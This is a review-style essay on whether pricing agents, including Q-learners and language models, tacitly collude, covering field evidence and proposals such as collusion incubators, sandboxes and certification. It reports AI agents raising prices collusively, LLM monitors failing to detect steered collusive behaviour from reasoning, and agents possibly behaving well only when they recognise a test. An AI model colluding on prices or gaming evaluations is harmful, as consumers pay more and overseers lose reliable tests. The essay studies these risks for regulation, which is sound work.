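Without live data, researchers have to argue about whether simulations are likely to overstate or understate collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that simple markets understate it, because real ones make coordination easier. The paper also argues that agents that can reach high prices with little information and no communication should be at least as able to do so in richer markets.

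The paper also summarises the opposing view. Real firms face uncertain demand, different costs, regulators, internal constraints, risks to their reputation, new competitors and changing conditions, all of which could make collusion rarer or shorter. On this view, a prompt to maximise profit in a small, closed, repeated game strongly encourages an agent to reason about long-term cooperation, which it might not do elsewhere.

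*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that the objection applies to any simulation, and that accepting it would rule out all market analysis. This reply doesn't work, because the record of merger simulation shows that researchers can measure a simulation's errors and find out which assumption caused them. The argument about capability is better, but it supports a narrower conclusion. An agent that can sustain high prices in a simple market may also be able to sustain them in a complicated one, but do so less often.

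Experiments that add realistic features one at a time are also inconclusive. The complications described earlier reduced the profit gain among Q-learners, which supports the critics. The evidence on language models is more mixed, since some combinations of different models reached higher profits than either model did alone.

The size and direction of the bias probably depend on the agent and the market. The errors of merger simulations also varied, with predicted price increases too small in Sweden and too large for most packaged goods. A tester can add demand shocks or a new competitor to the simulation to test their effect. Fear of regulators and concern for reputation are harder to include, because they act mainly on the managers who decide whether to keep an agent that raises prices.

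### What a test result would be worth

If researchers compared enough simulations with live markets, they could express a test's accuracy in two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of colluding agents that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless agents that it clears. The studies described so far report neither, because calculating them requires agents whose behaviour in real markets is known. The figures below are therefore illustrative.

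Suppose that 5 per cent of agents would collude after deployment, and that a test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. Out of 1,000 agents, 50 would collude and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 20 per cent of the 950 harmless agents, which is 190. The share of flagged agents that would really collude is

45 / (45 + 190) = 0.19

or about 19 per cent. Four out of five firms that failed the test would have done nothing wrong. A pass is more informative, since only 5 of the 765 agents that passed would collude.

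Catching more of the colluding agents would barely raise the share of flagged agents that would collude. A sensitivity of 100 per cent would raise it only to 21 per cent, whereas a specificity of 95 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. A second test of the flagged agents, as accurate as the first, would raise it to 52 per cent if the two tests' errors were independent. Running the same simulation again would not make them independent, because a wrong cost estimate would affect both runs. The share also depends on how common collusion is, and would be 82 per cent if half of all agents would collude.

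The other illustrative calculation concerns an agent that never colludes in its test. Suppose that it completes 21 independent runs, the number that Fish and colleagues used for each prompt, without once colluding. If its true rate of collusion per run were p, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − p)²¹. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

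(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.13

The agent could therefore collude in 13 per cent of runs and still have a reasonable chance of showing no collusion in the test. The tester would need 59 runs without collusion to lower that limit to 5 per cent.

These limits assume that each run is drawn independently from the situations the agent will face. Twenty-one runs with the same rival, prompt and demand formula don't meet that condition, so the agent's rate of collusion in the shop could be well above 13 per cent.

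## Evidence from real markets

To measure how often a test is right, researchers would need to test agents and then follow them into a market. The existing field studies cover pricing software already in use, so they allow only a rougher comparison with the simulations.

### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public database, which drivers' apps use to find cheap fuel. Rivals' software can read the same data. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017.

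Nobody had published a list of buyers, so the researchers inferred adoption from each station's behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, a statistical test picked the week for which behaviour before and after differed most. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this condition, some probably by coincidence, since even a station that never adopted the software has a week for which the difference is largest. But most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers' promotional material suggests that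 the software became widely available.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when it has an unusually good manager or when its local market is changing, and either could raise its margin anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a station adopts but should have no other connection with its margin. A headquarters that supports the software makes adoption cheaper for all its stations, regardless of local market conditions.

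By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. Margins should also have risen at stations without competitors if the software had merely predicted demand or costs better, or if a brand had decided to charge more everywhere.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station had adopted it. MSI's announcement of a later talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives a figure of 30 per cent.

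Where all the stations had adopted, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Because reaction speed was one of the signs used to identify adoption, the method guaranteed some increase in fast responses, but not the difference between cuts and rises. A reward-punishment scheme would produce that difference, but so would a simple rule to match lower prices.

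In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues report that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. They took the delay as evidence that the programs were learning not to compete. The draft also shows how much the results depend on the way adoption is inferred. Using three signs of adoption instead of four, they classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and estimated an average margin increase of 9 per cent. Their estimate for two-station markets, 38 per cent or 3.2 cents a litre, was close to the later one.

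Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same product, the higher margins could come from shared software rather than separate programs that learned to collude. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software in use, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Repricing tools on Amazon

On Amazon, pricing software at first lowered prices. Many sellers use repricing tools, which follow if-then rules such as "undercut the cheapest rival by one cent". Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that sellers cut their prices by 17 per cent when they started using such a tool, and that prices in their markets fell by almost 10 per cent.

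Suppliers of these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly jump back to a high price to encourage competitors to follow. After a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. If prices in one market fell by 9.7 per cent and then rose by 11.4 per cent, they would end at 0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006 times their starting level. Researchers who compared only the first and last prices would conclude that the software had no effect.

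The resulting price cycles resemble those of Klein's Q-learners, but somebody programmed these tools to restart the cycle. A model in which sellers choose a rule for their software and leave it to run fits Musolff's data best. In that model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Cycles were rare, even among products with at least one seller that used a repricing tool.

### How simple rules raise prices

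Software can also raise prices without learning or threatening anyone. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) starts from the fact that some online retailers change their prices more often than others. Their 2021 working paper used hourly data from five major retailers, each of which updated prices at its own regular interval. The faster retailers appeared to follow automatic rules that respond to slower rivals. Small sellers can also buy fast pricing tools. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown mention a supplier that charges $249 a month for a tool that reacts to competitors within 90 seconds, and $79 for one that reacts hourly.

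In the standard simulated market, a difference in pricing speed can produce the price leadership described earlier. If seller 1 changes its price only once a week, and seller 2's software always responds with the price that earns the most in that round, seller 1 earns the most by holding its price at about 1.64. Both sellers then earn more than the Nash profit, and the faster one gains more, earning about 29 a round.

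A rule that copies the rival's price has a stronger effect. If seller 2's software instantly matches any price that seller 1 sets, seller 1 can't win customers by cutting its price, so its best price is the monopoly price of 1.925. A rule to undercut by 0.05 hardly helps customers either. Seller 1's best price is then about 1.94, seller 2 charges 1.89, and they earn about 31 and 36 respectively. Prices stay this high only if one seller takes the other's rule into account when setting its own price. When both sellers use undercutting rules, prices keep falling, which may explain the initial fall on Amazon.

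Brown and MacKay's model, which is more general than these examples, also produces higher prices without collusion. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay (2022) treats these higher prices as a distinct harm to consumers that arises in competitive markets.

Rule-based tools remain far more common in online retail than reinforcement learners, according to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's laboratory experiment, people used a dashboard modelled on commercial ones to design a pricing rule, which then competed with another person's rule for 50 periods. Prices rose under most of the design changes the researchers tried, including a warning about price wars, and were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. When language models designed the rules, reasoning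 models reached substantially higher prices than people did, while models without reasoning reached low prices.

A simulation that contains only learning agents therefore has the wrong rivals for a market like Amazon. Rivals that follow repricing rules would be more realistic, and they are easy to simulate because each rule is short and does the same thing every time.

### Shared bidding software in Australia

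*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries in Australia's electricity market, where it is possible to identify the bidding software. The batteries store power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, and their owners leave most of the bidding to commercial programs. Two of these programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier Eschenbaum could identify.

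Eschenbaum looked for times when a battery held back power that it could have sold at a profit, and recalculated the market price as if it had sold that power. The extra sale would often have reduced the profits of other companies' batteries that used the same software. The study estimates how much weight, λ, the bids gave to those profits:

value of a sale = the battery's own gain + λ × the change in profit of same-software rivals

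For example, suppose a sale would earn the owner $100 and cost those rivals $130. The battery sells if λ = 0 but holds back if λ = 1.

The estimate was close to 1 during the evening peak, but only when one supplier's software controlled between roughly 30 and 70 per cent of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Below 30 per cent, there was no sign that the bids reflected rivals' profits. Above 70 per cent, a single owner held most of the capacity, so there was too little information for the test. As a check, Eschenbaum compared the real groups with 500 artificial groups of batteries that used different software, and none of them explained the bids as well. The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year.

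Separate companies owned these batteries, so an authority that counted owners would have mistakenly seen ordinary competition. A simulation that models each owner's agent as an independent rival would have the same flaw.

### AI pricing jobs and markups

Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, cover the whole American economy but have to measure adoption even more indirectly. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised a job that requires AI skills and mentions pricing. Such jobs grew from 0.12 per cent of all pricing jobs in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2025, according to the San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026).

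Between 2010 and 2023, each additional percentage-point rise in this share at a firm went with about 0.26 per cent of extra markup growth. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.07 to 0.58 in the simplest comparison and from 0.02 to 0.50 after adjustment for firms' size, productivity and other characteristics.

Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. That firm has no rival to collude with, so higher markups among adopters are not evidence of collusion. A job advertisement also doesn't show which algorithm the firm later used.

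### Language models in live pricing

Keppo and colleagues report that Delta has announced it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but they consider such deployments too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Fish and colleagues also name Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu but do not estimate the effect on prices, and no one else seems to have published an estimate. The results for language models described in earlier sections are therefore untested in real markets.

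The airlines are likely to be the more informative cases. A few carriers compete on the same routes every day, as in the simulations, and anyone can look up their fares. Sellers on Xianyu offer second-hand goods, so many of them probably never face the same competitor twice, and in theory such sellers have little opportunity to collude.

### Simulated and real results compared

| Prediction | Simulations | Real markets |
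|---|---|---|
| Direction | Prices mostly above the Nash level | Margins up at German stations with rivals; prices on Amazon down at first, then up with resetting |
| Number of rivals | Collusion usually weaker with more sellers | No increase at stations without rivals; resetting raised prices with fewer than six serious competitors |
| Joint adoption | Mixed pairs often charge less than identical ones | All local stations needed in Germany; a share of about 30% in Australia; one resetting seller enough on Amazon |
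| Speed | Hundreds of thousands of rounds for Q-learners, often under 30 for language models | About a year in Germany |
| Size | Margins 17 to 67% above the Nash margin for language models | Margins 30 to 40% above those without adoption in Germany |

Whether pricing software raises or lowers prices depends on what else it controls. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, paired data from Amazon with a simulation in which learning agents chose both prices and advertising bids. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices could end up below the competitive level when shoppers looked at few products, and rose above it when shoppers compared more. The standard simulated market has no advertising, so it could not have predicted the lower prices.

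The German results on joint adoption match Keppo and colleagues' finding that agents collude less when they differ from each other, but the comparison is loose. Both agents in their mixed pairs were programs, whereas a German station without the software presumably had a person setting its prices. Brown and MacKay's theory also implies that one firm with faster software is enough to raise everyone's prices.

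The delay in Germany is consistent with slow learning in calendar time, but not in the number of price changes. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) reports that German stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day before a reform in 2026. The rate was probably lower in 2017, but even 20 changes a day comes to only about 7,300 a year, while Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds on average. Clark and Ershov explain that such programs first train on historical data, which may have helped the German software learn faster. Alternatively, the delay may have had nothing to do with learning. For instance, managers may have taken a year to trust the software enough to stop overruling it.

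The simulated price increases span such a wide range that the German figure was unlikely to fall outside it. The simulated increases are also measured from the Nash price, while the German ones are measured from what the stations charged before, which may already have been above the Nash price.

### Why the agreement is weak confirmation

The simulations predict higher margins after adoption, but other explanations, such as price matching or shared software, predict them too. Suppose, for illustration, that margins would rise in 90 per cent of markets if the simulations were a good guide, and in 60 per cent if they were not. A rise would then multiply the odds that the simulations are a good guide by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which would move someone who started at 50 per cent to 60 per cent. If a rise is likely either way, observing one can't do much to show whether the simulations are a good guide.

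Researchers also seldom know which pricing program a firm was running. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. According to Zhao's slides on the advertising study, the researchers inferred the use of algorithms on Amazon from correlated prices. The German software might have resembled a Q-learner, which would support the simulations of learning agents. It might instead have matched competitors' price cuts by a fixed rule, in which case it would not be evidence for or against those simulations.

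No study found so far tests a named agent in a simulation and then follows it into a market with competitors. Project Vend comes close, but its shop had no rival agent. Eschenbaum's study examines named software with real competitors but reports no earlier simulation of that software. Abada and Lambin simulated energy storage and, according to Eschenbaum, cited Tesla Autobidder as their motivating example, but the agents they simulated were Q-learners.

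### A paired study

A study that filled this gap would begin with one version of one agent, including its prompt and data access. Researchers would estimate demand from past sales and take costs from the firms' accounts, then simulate the agent against the rivals' actual software. Before the launch, they would publish forecasts of the margin, the time needed to reach it, and the agent's response to a price cut. The last two forecasts would help separate learned collusion from price matching, which should raise margins sooner.

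The launch should be randomised across local markets, so that no seller gets the agent in some markets, one seller gets it in others, and all sellers get it in the rest. Randomisation would replace the instrumental variable used in Germany, and the researchers would know the adoption dates. If the German delay is typical, they would have to follow the markets for well over a year. In a few markets, one seller could also cut its price for a day to see how the others reacted.

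The number of markets depends on how precise a forecast the study is meant to check. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference Δ between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

markets, where σ is the standard deviation of margin changes across markets. If σ were 25 percentage points, 44 markets per group would be enough to detect a 15 per cent rise in margins. Detecting a 5-point error in the forecast would take 392. A study could therefore check the direction of the effect with a modest number of markets, but checking the exact level would require a very large one.

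Staff might also interfere with the agent. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let people choose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm. Many did, but some kept overriding it and others undercut its prices. Prices fell in later games. A paired study would have to record every override, or it would compare a simulated agent's prices with real prices set by both the agent and a manager.

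Competitors could hardly organise a randomised trial of pricing agents themselves, because agreeing to install the same agent might break competition law. A software supplier with many client firms could randomise the order in which it offers them a new version, ideally with an authority supervising and a rule that the trial stops if profit margins reach a set level. Some of those firms' customers would still pay more during the trial.

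## Proposals to require testing before deployment

By 2016, legal scholars had suggested simulated tests for pricing algorithms, before there was field evidence that such algorithms raise prices. Some of the proposed tests would help officials design better market rules. Others would determine whether a firm may use a particular agent, which requires a much more reliable forecast.

### The collusion incubator

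Ariel Ezrachi, a professor of competition law at Oxford, and Maurice Stucke, a former antitrust lawyer at the US Department of Justice, proposed a "collusion incubator" in *Algorithmic Collusion: Problems and Counter-Measures* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017), a note for the OECD. Officials would use it to test measures against tacit collusion. They would let pricing programs learn to collude in a simulated market, change one of the market's rules and see whether prices fell.

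Secret discounts are one measure that could be tested. They should weaken tacit collusion because rivals can't punish a price cut they don't see. But Ezrachi and Stucke warn that sellers could also use the customer data used to target these discounts to work out how much each buyer is willing to pay, and charge accordingly.

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest have since run what amounts to an incubator for online marketplaces, described in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021). They let Q-learners compete on a simulated platform that controls which products shoppers see. Under one rule, the platform showed only the cheapest products in each round. When the Q-learners gave a lot of weight to future profit, the results were mixed, because shoppers sometimes lost more from the narrower choice than they gained from lower prices. Under a second rule, if a seller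 cut its price, shoppers still saw its product in later rounds even if rivals undercut it slightly. This made retaliation less effective. Prices fell substantially, and shoppers gained in a wide range of simulated markets.

Officials use an incubator only to find out which rules lower prices, not to judge individual firms, so it can be useful even if the simulated price levels are wrong. The main risk is that a rule that lowers prices among Q-learners may not do so with the software sellers actually use.

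### Bans on collusive pricing rules

Harrington proposes making certain pricing rules illegal even if the firms had not agreed on anything. Courts tolerate tacit collusion partly because they can't see a manager's strategy, but investigators can examine the strategy of a pricing program. They can read its code (static testing) or feed it market data and record the prices it sets (dynamic testing). Investigators can make sense of a Q-learner's table by reading it, but not a large neural network, so most tests would be dynamic.

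A dynamic test could change only the rival's last price while keeping costs and demand fixed. If the rival cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.66 in the standard market, a seller that chooses the most profitable reply for a single round would lower its own price by about 0.05, from 1.605 to 1.555. The Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues trained cut their prices by 0.24 after a forced price cut. A ban on any response to rivals' prices would therefore prohibit ordinary competitive responses, and the legal limit would have to lie between 0.05 and 0.24.

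Harrington suggests judging a proposed ban by its likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(banned, if the rule is collusive) / Pr(banned, if the rule is competitive)

A ban that caught 90 per cent of collusive rules and 20 per cent of competitive ones would have a ratio of 4.5. Harrington is hopeful that a high ratio is possible, because the features that make pricing software efficient seem to differ from those that support collusion. A program can estimate demand, react quickly to cost changes and tailor prices to customers without trying to influence its rivals' future prices.

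The firm would not need permission to launch, but it would test its own program regularly because a learning program keeps changing. A court could test the program again after a complaint, though by then the program might no longer follow the rule that had raised suspicion. Harrington suggests Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act as the legal basis, which forbids unfair methods of competition and doesn't require an agreement.

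Harrington also co-wrote an article in *Science* (Calvano, Calzolari et al., 2020) that sets out the research needed to apply such a ban. Researchers would first produce collusion in realistic simulated markets, then look for the pricing rules behind it, and finally try to stop programs from learning those rules. The article names three signs to look for: a temporary price war after a forced price cut, prices that copy a rival's, and a stronger response to price cuts than to price rises. Lawmakers could then ban the rules or make firms responsible for whatever rules their programs learn. As a precedent for a ban, the article cites *U.S. v. Coscia*, a 2017 American case that made certain programmed trading rules illegal.

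Later experiments make these signs look less reliable. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners cut their prices whether a rival had raised or cut its own, so a test for unequal responses might not flag them. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents kept prices high but rarely responded when a rival undercut them, so a test for retaliation could also miss them.

Chen (2026) argues in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* that searching for collusion overlooks the higher prices that can result when competing sellers' software differs in speed. Chen would therefore regulate the data that pricing systems use and how suppliers design those systems.

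### A supervised trial in the real market

In *Pricing Algorithms and Antitrust Enforcement*, Van Cleynenbreugel (2024) proposes an "antitrust sandbox" for pricing algorithms. Financial regulators use sandboxes to let firms test new products under supervision, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began setting them up in 2014. Under the proposal, a firm would apply to the competition authority and provide technical and economic information about its algorithm. It would then use the algorithm on real customers, rather than in a simulated market, for a limited time and in a limited area. A team of economists, lawyers and software experts would monitor the trial. At the end, the firm could keep, change or drop the algorithm.

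The authority would have to decide in advance who may apply, how long the trial lasts and how to measure harm to competition. Van Cleynenbreugel doesn't propose a specific pass mark. During the trial, firms might receive immunity from fines or protection from some private lawsuits, because few would otherwise volunteer to show an authority how their software sets prices.

The sandbox uses real customers and rivals, so testers don't have to choose realistic ones. But those customers would pay any higher prices, and limits on private lawsuits could leave them without compensation. The trial also has to be long enough, since a six-month sandbox would have ended too early to detect the delayed rise in margins at German petrol stations.

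A sandbox would be more informative if the authority first simulated the agent and published its forecast. Comparing the forecast with the trial's results would help validate the simulation, if enough firms took part.

### Certification before use

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* makes the strictest proposal. The law would presume that reasoning agents collude, and a firm could not let an agent make market decisions until the agent's behaviour in tests had shown otherwise.

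The paper rules out reading the agent's reasoning as a substitute for testing its behaviour, citing an experiment on the small DeepSeek model. The researchers simulated ten short continuations from each round of ten finished runs to see which rounds had moved the market towards collusion or competition. They took the rounds with the 50 largest moves in each direction and compared the model's internal activity between the two groups while it wrote its reasoning. The difference gave them a steering vector, a set of numbers they could add to that activity as the model wrote.

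Steering a small model in the competitive direction brought the average price to 1.494 and the profit gain to 0.01. Steering it equally hard in the other direction raised the profit gain to 0.78. When the same model judged the written reasoning, its estimate of the probability of collusion stayed between 32 and 34 per cent throughout. Seven language models used as judges, six of them different from the one under test, also failed to track the change in behaviour. An inspector who read the reasoning could therefore approve a strongly collusive agent.

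The table compares certification with the earlier proposals.

| Proposal | Who tests, and when | Rivals in the test | Pass mark | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion incubator | Officials, when they design rules | Simulated pricing programs | None | Changes to market rules |
| Harrington's ban | The firm during use; a court after a complaint | Rival prices chosen by the tester | No banned property | Liability for using a banned rule |
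| *Science* article | Researchers first, then authorities or firms | Trained programs, with forced price cuts | No collusive pricing rule | A ban, or liability for learned rules |
| Antitrust sandbox | The authority and the firm, during a live trial | The firm's real competitors | Set by the authority in advance | Continue, change or stop |
| Certification | Tester not specified; before use | Copies of the agent, and known collusive and competitive policies | Prices and profits near the Nash level | No use without a certificate |

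### An imagined certificate

Suppose an online shop wants GPT-5.4 to set the prices of 2,000 products in five regions. Its headphones have one serious competitor, and demand for them follows the standard formula. The certification paper describes principles rather than a finished procedure, so an authority would have to settle many details before testing this agent.

The authority would keep its tests off the public internet and replace them often, to prevent developers from training a model to pass. It could not use the standard market unchanged, because the benchmark prices appear in published papers. It could vary the costs, qualities and price scale, but the shop would then be unable to run the test in advance and might not understand why its agent had failed. This secrecy conflicts with the principle on which Harrington's ban depends, that managers should be able to check whether they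 are obeying the law. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and the pass mark but keep the market's values secret.

To pass, the agent would need both a low profit gain and prices near the Nash level. When the small DeepSeek model's prompt included the definition of a cartel, the model set prices so high that its extra profit disappeared, so it would have passed a test that measured only profits.

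The paper doesn't say how near is near enough. If the authority allowed a profit gain of up to 0.10, two identical sellers could both charge about 1.50, which is 2 per cent above the Nash price. Based on the GPT-5.4 results described earlier, the shop's agent would fail if it were told only to maximise profit, but would pass if one added sentence told it to avoid collusion.

Both results come from tests against a copy of the same agent. The paper would also test against other rivals, including known collusive and competitive policies, but against these its measure of collusion, profit gain, can rate a competitive agent as more collusive than one that colludes. Suppose the test rival charges the monopoly price, 1.925. If the shop's agent matches that price, it earns 33.75 and has a profit gain of 1. If it undercuts to 1.662, as a competitive seller would, it earns 41.17 in that round and has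 a profit gain of 1.65.

Averaging the two sellers' profits lowers the undercutting agent's score to 0.73. This ranks the two responses correctly, but the agent still fails because of its rival's price. A fairer test would compare the agent's price with the price that would earn it the most in a single round against that rival, or measure how much the agent lowered the average price customers paid. Here, undercutting lowers that average from 1.925 to about 1.73.

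The certificate would apply only to a fixed prompt template. Extra system prompts, fine-tuning or changes to the model's internal activity would void it. The shop would need a new test if it deleted the sentence about avoiding collusion, or if it added an instruction to clear stock before Christmas, even though that instruction would probably lower prices.

Other changes are harder to classify. An agent's own notes can raise its prices even if the template stays the same, as the sentences that Fish and colleagues implanted did. The authority could ban notes, or test the agent for long enough to see what it writes. It would also need a rule for when the developer updates the model. If the competitor bought new software, the shop's certificate would presumably remain valid, even though the authority had tested a market that no longer existed.

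A dishonest shop could submit a mild prompt and use a different one after approval. Voiding the certificate deters this only if the authority can detect the change, so the shop would have to keep records of its live prompts. The authority should also limit repeated attempts, because an agent with a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck would have a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The paper suggests examining the model's internal activity to check whether an agent behaves well only because it recognises the test. Since the shop rents its model over the internet, this would require the model developer's cooperation.

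The shop would also have to choose between narrow and broad certificates. A narrow certificate might cover one product, prompt, price scale and region, so the shop would need 10,000 of them. At $100 each, about what Garra spent on an entire set of experiments, the computing would cost $1 million. If the authority let the shop sort its products into 20 nationwide groups, the cost would fall to $2,000, but each certificate would cover products with different customers and competitors.

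A broad certificate would approve a model for many uses. The paper cites its steering experiments as some support for this, because steering also worked at other price scales and in another model family. Those results are evidence that one treatment can make several agents more competitive, but they do not show that an untreated agent that passes in one market will pass in another. The treatment is also easy to reverse, so the paper adds that a certified treatment must be hard to undo.

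### The law in December 2026

None of the laws, rulings and guidelines below requires the shop to simulate collusion. Most concern software that competitors share or data that they pool, but the shop's agent works for one seller and sees only public prices.

California's law, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026. As Chen explains, it forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm in a conspiracy, or from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law does not require algorithms to pass any test.

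New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only rented homes. It forbids landlords from setting rents with a service that combines data from two or more property owners and recommends prices or other terms. It treats doing so as an unlawful agreement. Chen notes that the law has no exception for public data. Using such a service to set rents is a violation regardless of what prices the software would produce in a simulation.

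The US Department of Justice agreed in November 2025 to settle its case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents. The department had accused it of helping landlords coordinate. The proposed judgment restricts the software's use of competing landlords' non-public data and provides for a court-appointed monitor to check that RealPage complies. Its terms don't include a test for tacit collusion.

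The most important recent court ruling is the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, of 29 July 2026, which revived a lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed. Hotel guests accuse several Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room prices through software from Cendyn. According to MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026), the judges faulted the lower court for not considering the allegations in light of the "complexity and novelty of dynamic pricing algorithms".

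A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026) explains that the court held only that the allegations make an agreement plausible, and sent the case back without deciding whether the hotels colluded. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have considered such claims, had upheld a dismissal. In that case, which also involved Cendyn, the trial judge compared the software to a lawyer who learns from every client but never agrees to share one client's secrets with another.

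Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that such claims can survive if competitors allegedly gave a software company non-public data that it pooled to recommend prices. Courts tend to dismiss claims that don't involve such pooling. A claim over an agent like the shop's, which learns tacit collusion from public prices, would therefore be more likely to be dismissed.

European law has a similar gap. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines whether this prohibition can apply to self-learning systems that coordinate prices without human input, a scenario that Ezrachi and Stucke call the "digital eye". The European Commission's September 2026 guidelines on exclusionary abuse deal with dominant firms that shut out competitors rather than collusion.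 Such guidelines explain how the Commission applies an existing prohibition and do not require firms to test their products.

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a testing scheme. It provides for sandboxes in which providers can develop and test new AI systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision, in real-world conditions where appropriate. Participation is voluntary, and the Act does not require a sandbox to include a simulated market or a test for collusion. Van Cleynenbreugel writes that an AI system that meets all the Act's requirements, and even completes a sandbox, can still break competition law.

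### Objections to mandatory testing

Certification would burden small firms most. Computing is a minor part of the cost, since someone also has to estimate demand, describe the rivals and interpret the results. A small seller with a cheap repricing tool could hardly afford such a study. Large suppliers can afford tests and already run trials for their own purposes. Ezrachi and Stucke mention one by a2i Systems, in which petrol stations that used its software earned margins 5 per cent higher than a control group.

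The supplier could therefore obtain one certificate and spread the cost among its customers. But this would encourage competing sellers to use the same approved agent, which can make coordination easier, as the Australian batteries' bids suggest. Exempting small sellers would be simpler, although one seller with a resetting strategy was enough to raise prices in some Amazon markets.

A more fundamental objection is that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than people. A manager may lawfully watch a rival's prices and decide not to undercut them, so it seems inconsistent to forbid a program from doing the same. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the FTC, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to do something, an algorithm probably isn't either. The converse of this rule would allow algorithms to collude tacitly,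 since people may lawfully do so.

The certification paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because it is difficult, unstable and hard to prove, and that AI agents remove the first two limits. The evidence for this is mixed. Q-learners collude more readily in groups of three and four than people did in early laboratory experiments, but their collusion usually collapses when they meet new rivals. Harrington argues that an authority can run a program thousands of times under controlled conditions, which it can't do with a manager. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how well machines collude. It justifies different methods of proof, though perhaps not a presumption of guilt.

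False alarms could make certification expensive even for honest firms. At the illustrative error rates from the validation section, about four in five agents that fail would be harmless. Van Cleynenbreugel fears that firms would give up useful pricing software to avoid legal risk, and that developers would then stop improving it.

Supporters could reply that a failed agent may be easy to repair. One sentence was enough to fix GPT-5.4, although that remedy didn't work for the small DeepSeek model or GPT-5-mini. False alarms would do less harm if a failure led to a second, independent test or a supervised trial instead of a ban. The authority could also reserve mandatory tests for markets with few sellers and public prices, where collusion is more likely and a larger share of the alarms would be correct.

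The certification paper rejects monitoring after deployment as a substitute for testing beforehand, because agents can collude without leaving evidence that they coordinated. This is a good argument against relying on proof of an agreement. It is weaker against the price audits that Hartline and colleagues propose, because those do not need such proof and take place in the real market, with the agents' actual rivals.

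The hardest case is when two agents pass separately and then keep prices high together. Testing against varied rivals makes this less likely, but no authority could test every combination. There may be no agreement to prosecute, and each firm could point to its certificate. The *Science* article suggests holding firms responsible for the rules their programs learn. That would settle who is liable, but a firm could then have to pay for harm caused by its competitor's software. A more moderate rule would protect certified firms from fines for past prices but let the authority order changes.

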